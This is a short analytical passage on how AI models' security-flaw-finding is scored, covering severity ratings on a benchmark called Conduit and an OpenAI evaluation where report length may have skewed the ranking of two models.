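Crediting every real flaw leaves open how serious each one is. On Conduit, GLM-5.3 found more security flaws per run than GPT-5.6 Luna, but Luna found slightly more that were rated critical or high (60.5, against 57.0 for GLM-5.3). Models assigned those ratings, which Galea Curmi and Wilde say are usually too high.

OpenAI runs an internal evaluation that rewards finding any severe and actionable flaw, known or new, along with a working PoC and a good written report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on it. OpenAI believes this is because the cyber model sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. If so, Sol scored higher because of its reports, and treating the score as a measure of bug-finding would rank the two models in the wrong order.

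The explanation is plausible, since GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on OpenAI's test of finding severe zero-days, which also scores the write-up. Scoring the flaw, the proof and the report separately would test it. Adding the report requirements to the harness's instructions would probably recover some of the lost points, so the gap may be partly due to the harness. Scoring reports makes sense for maintainers, who take longer to check and fix a flaw when the report is thin, but an attacker has no use for a report.
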